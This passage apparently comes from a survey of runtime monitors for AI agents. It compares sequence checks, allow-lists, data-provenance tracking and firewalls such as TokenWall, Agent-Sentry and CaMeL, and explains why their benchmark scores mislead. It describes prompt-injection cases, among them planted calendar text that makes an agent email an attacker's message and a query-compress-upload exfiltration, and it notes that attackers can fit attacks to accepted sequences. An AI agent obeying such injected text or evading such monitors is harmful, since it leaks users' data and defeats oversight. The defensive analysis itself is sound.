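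Synthetic traces have the same problem if they come from shared templates. Suppose someone generates 1,000 ticket runs from 20 templates, ten harmless and ten harmful, and randomly assigns 70% to training and 30% to testing. Each template then has about 35 runs in the training set, so a classifier can get a perfect test score by memorising the 20 templates, even if none of them occur in the company's real traffic. Holding out whole templates would give a more realistic score, but only for traces that the same generator could produce.

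Mixing data sources can also make a detector look better than it is. Zavrak's combined dataset adds 832 ordinary sessions, and no attacks, from a different agent framework. XGBoost's AUROC rises to 0.986, but a classifier could get many of the added sessions right by recognising the framework, so Zavrak does not treat the result as evidence that pooling data improves detection.

The proportion of attacks in a test can also mislead, because it affects the share of alarms that are correct. In RAS-Eval, 86% of sessions contain an attack, so about 98% of the content network's alarms would be correct at the rates above. If 1% of sessions contained an attack, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

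*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) describes a model that did much better on a security test than at classifying workflow traces. Del Rosario trained the security-focused language model on 80,851 examples, including 35,026 synthetic traces that another model had written from templates. After further training, it answered 74% of the questions on a multiple-choice security test correctly. He then gave it 30 workflow traces to classify as benign, suspicious or malicious. It called 9 of the 15 malicious traces malicious, but also 10 of the 15 benign ones, and labelled the rest suspicious, so it classified none of the benign traces correctly.

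Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of the training data concerned attacks, and concludes that the model had learned to treat any sequence of several actions as a threat. In one false alarm, it labeled as data theft a workflow that queries a database, generates a PDF and emails the report. One of the real attacks it caught queries a database, compresses the result and uploads it to an outside server. The steps are nearly the same in both, and the important difference is who receives the data. Thirty traces are too few for a precise error rate, but enough to show that the test score was a poor guide.

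Results can also drop from one benchmark to another that uses the same tools. *Agent-Sentry*, the monitor that records where each argument came from, allowed 96.4% of ordinary runs on a benchmark that its developers generated with a language model. It allowed 64.4% on the original hand-written tasks of AgentDojo and AgentDyn. *Agent-Sentry* attributes the drop partly to unfamiliar tool sequences and partly to requests such as "read 'payments.txt' and pay the bill", which require the agent to get the account number from a file that an attacker could have altered. The generated requests more often included the account number.

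### Lists of allowed values

The simplest addition to a sequence check is a list of permitted values for each argument. This works for arguments with few legitimate values. Dang's exact matching of sensitive arguments reduced evasion by rewording to 0.4%. A list doesn't help with the wrong-record run, because 733 and 734 belong to real customers and have to be on it.

One of *Agent-Sentry*'s test cases has the same difficulty. In some tasks, the user asks the agent to email a colleague called Lily. In another, the user asks only to delete a calendar event, but an attacker has planted text instructing the agent to email Lily the attacker's message. Including her address in a list of permitted recipients allows the attack, but leaving it out blocks the legitimate emails. *Agent-Sentry* tested Progent, a system that relies on such lists, and found that it blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed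 only 69.2% of ordinary runs. Lists work even less well for message bodies and web addresses, which are often new on every call.

### Tracking where data came from and where it goes

A monitor can instead check where a value came from. For the ticket agent, it could require the record number to come from the ticket's customer field, which the ticket software fills in, and not from the text of a message. The run with record 734 would then fail this check, even though 734 is a valid number.

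In the calendar case, *Agent-Sentry* finds that Lily's address came from a tool result that an outsider could have influenced. It passes the call to a language model, which compares the call with the user's request and blocks it because the request doesn't include an instruction to email anyone. This comparison also covers part of the blind spot about purpose, since the user's request supplies a purpose that the general procedure doesn't. But *Agent-Sentry* acknowledges that the check may miss a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. The monitor also relies on the agent's own model to report where values came from. It checks these reports against the text of earlier tool results, but that doesn't catch every wrong report.

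In ordinary software, *taint tracking* attaches a label to a piece of data and carries the label along whenever the program copies or changes the data. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains that this method doesn't transfer directly to agents because a language model may summarise, translate or paraphrase the data, leaving no copied text to follow. Untrusted text can also influence which tool the agent chooses without appearing in any argument.

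One response is to limit what untrusted data can affect. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes CaMeL, which keeps outside data separate from the decisions about which actions to take, and Fides, which enforces secrecy and trustworthiness labels during the run. In *Agent-Sentry*'s comparison, CaMeL's strict separation blocked 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of ordinary runs.

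Before each call, PACE compares the arguments with a record of earlier values and their origins, and checks whether the user's request authorises the call's effects. It can recognise a registered password in several standard encodings, but not one that the agent has paraphrased or split into pieces. When Li and colleagues removed components in 1,167 paired cases, they attributed most of the security gains to the check on effects. Checking whether the user authorised an email to a given address may therefore improve security more than tracing every word in the email, at least on their benchmarks.

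### TokenWall

*Token-Flow Firewall* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TokenWall, which audits data flows in assistants that keep memories and skills between sessions. Harmful text can enter such an assistant on one day and take effect on another.

TokenWall intercepts text just before it reaches a protected destination, such as the agent's memory, a tool or an outside recipient. It records the text, its source, its destination and the relevant permissions. Fixed rules stop obvious violations. A small language model on the user's system then examines the record and decides whether to allow the transfer, rewrite the text without the risky part, ask a person or block the transfer. Uncertain or high-impact cases go to a larger model. If the small model returns an invalid report or takes too long, TokenWall blocks the transfer.

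If the ticket agent sent a customer record to an outside address, the audit record would differ from the one for sending the same data back to the database, but both transfers might appear as *w* in the sequence.

Wang and colleagues tested TokenWall on CIK-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on such assistants. Of 88 attacks, 12.5% succeeded against TokenWall and 14.7% against ClawKeeper, the best of seven other defences, a difference of two attacks. TokenWall had clearer advantages in speed and in how often it needed a person. It took an average of 16.9 seconds per attack case, compared with 64.3 for ClawKeeper, and referred 33.0% of attack cases to a person, compared with 69.3%. These referrals count as stopped attacks, which assumes that the person would refuse.

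TokenWall let 37 of the 38 benign cases (97.4%) through, referred none to a person and added an average of 0.69 seconds. ClawSec, another of the defences, let the same number through but asked a person about every case. With only one failure in 38 cases, the 95% interval for TokenWall's failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 14%, so an operator couldn't tell from this test whether it would interrupt one ordinary task in 1,000 or one in ten.

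Without the larger model, the success rate of attacks rose to 20.4%. TokenWall also depends on the software around the agent to report sources and permissions correctly, so it cannot detect a transfer that bypasses that software.

### Fuller logging

Only better observation can help with unlogged effects. Zhou and Zhang describe systems that work below the level of tool calls, such as ceLLMate, which intercepts a browser's requests, and AgentBound, which restricts the processes that run an agent's tools. Such systems can observe or stop a connection that a script opens without a separate tool call. For the ticket agent, the equivalent would be to log the database's outgoing traffic and each record's state before and after a write.

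The log should also preserve failed attempts. PACE keeps blocked, cancelled and uncertain calls in a record that it never rewrites, so a reviewer can check a decision later without rerunning the agent. But fuller logs contain more private data. Zavrak notes that a monitor may have only metadata where privacy rules restrict inspection of content.

### The case for narrowing the sequences anyway

Defenders of sequence checks can accept all three blind spots and still argue that the checks are worthwhile. *Agent-Sentry* argues that most agents do a limited job and don't need every combination of their tools. An email agent seldom forwards a message and then deletes it, and blocking that combination removes a way to steal a message and hide the evidence.

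Narrowing the permitted sequences also makes the other checks easier. If the ticket agent can only open, read, write and close, an attacker can't make it send an email or run a script through its tools. The remaining attacks must use a read or a write inside an open ticket, so engineers can focus on the arguments of those two calls. *AgentGuardian* (2026) combines sequence and argument checks by learning a graph of valid tool sequences from recorded runs and adding limits on the inputs to each tool.

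The argument is strongest for fixed workflows, where Dang's monitor let through far fewer attacks than it did when monitoring a research agent. Even the general rules in the MonPoly study flagged most successful AgentDojo attacks, though they also raised many false alarms.

These results depend on the kinds of attack in each benchmark. A sequence check does well against attacks that add an out-of-place call but badly against ones like RAS-Eval's, which mostly keep the calls and change their content. Intrusion-detection research showed long ago that attackers can fit an attack to a sequence the monitor accepts. A sequence check will therefore probably stop a smaller share of attacks once attackers know about it, so operators should test argument and data-flow checks on attacks that already pass the sequence check.
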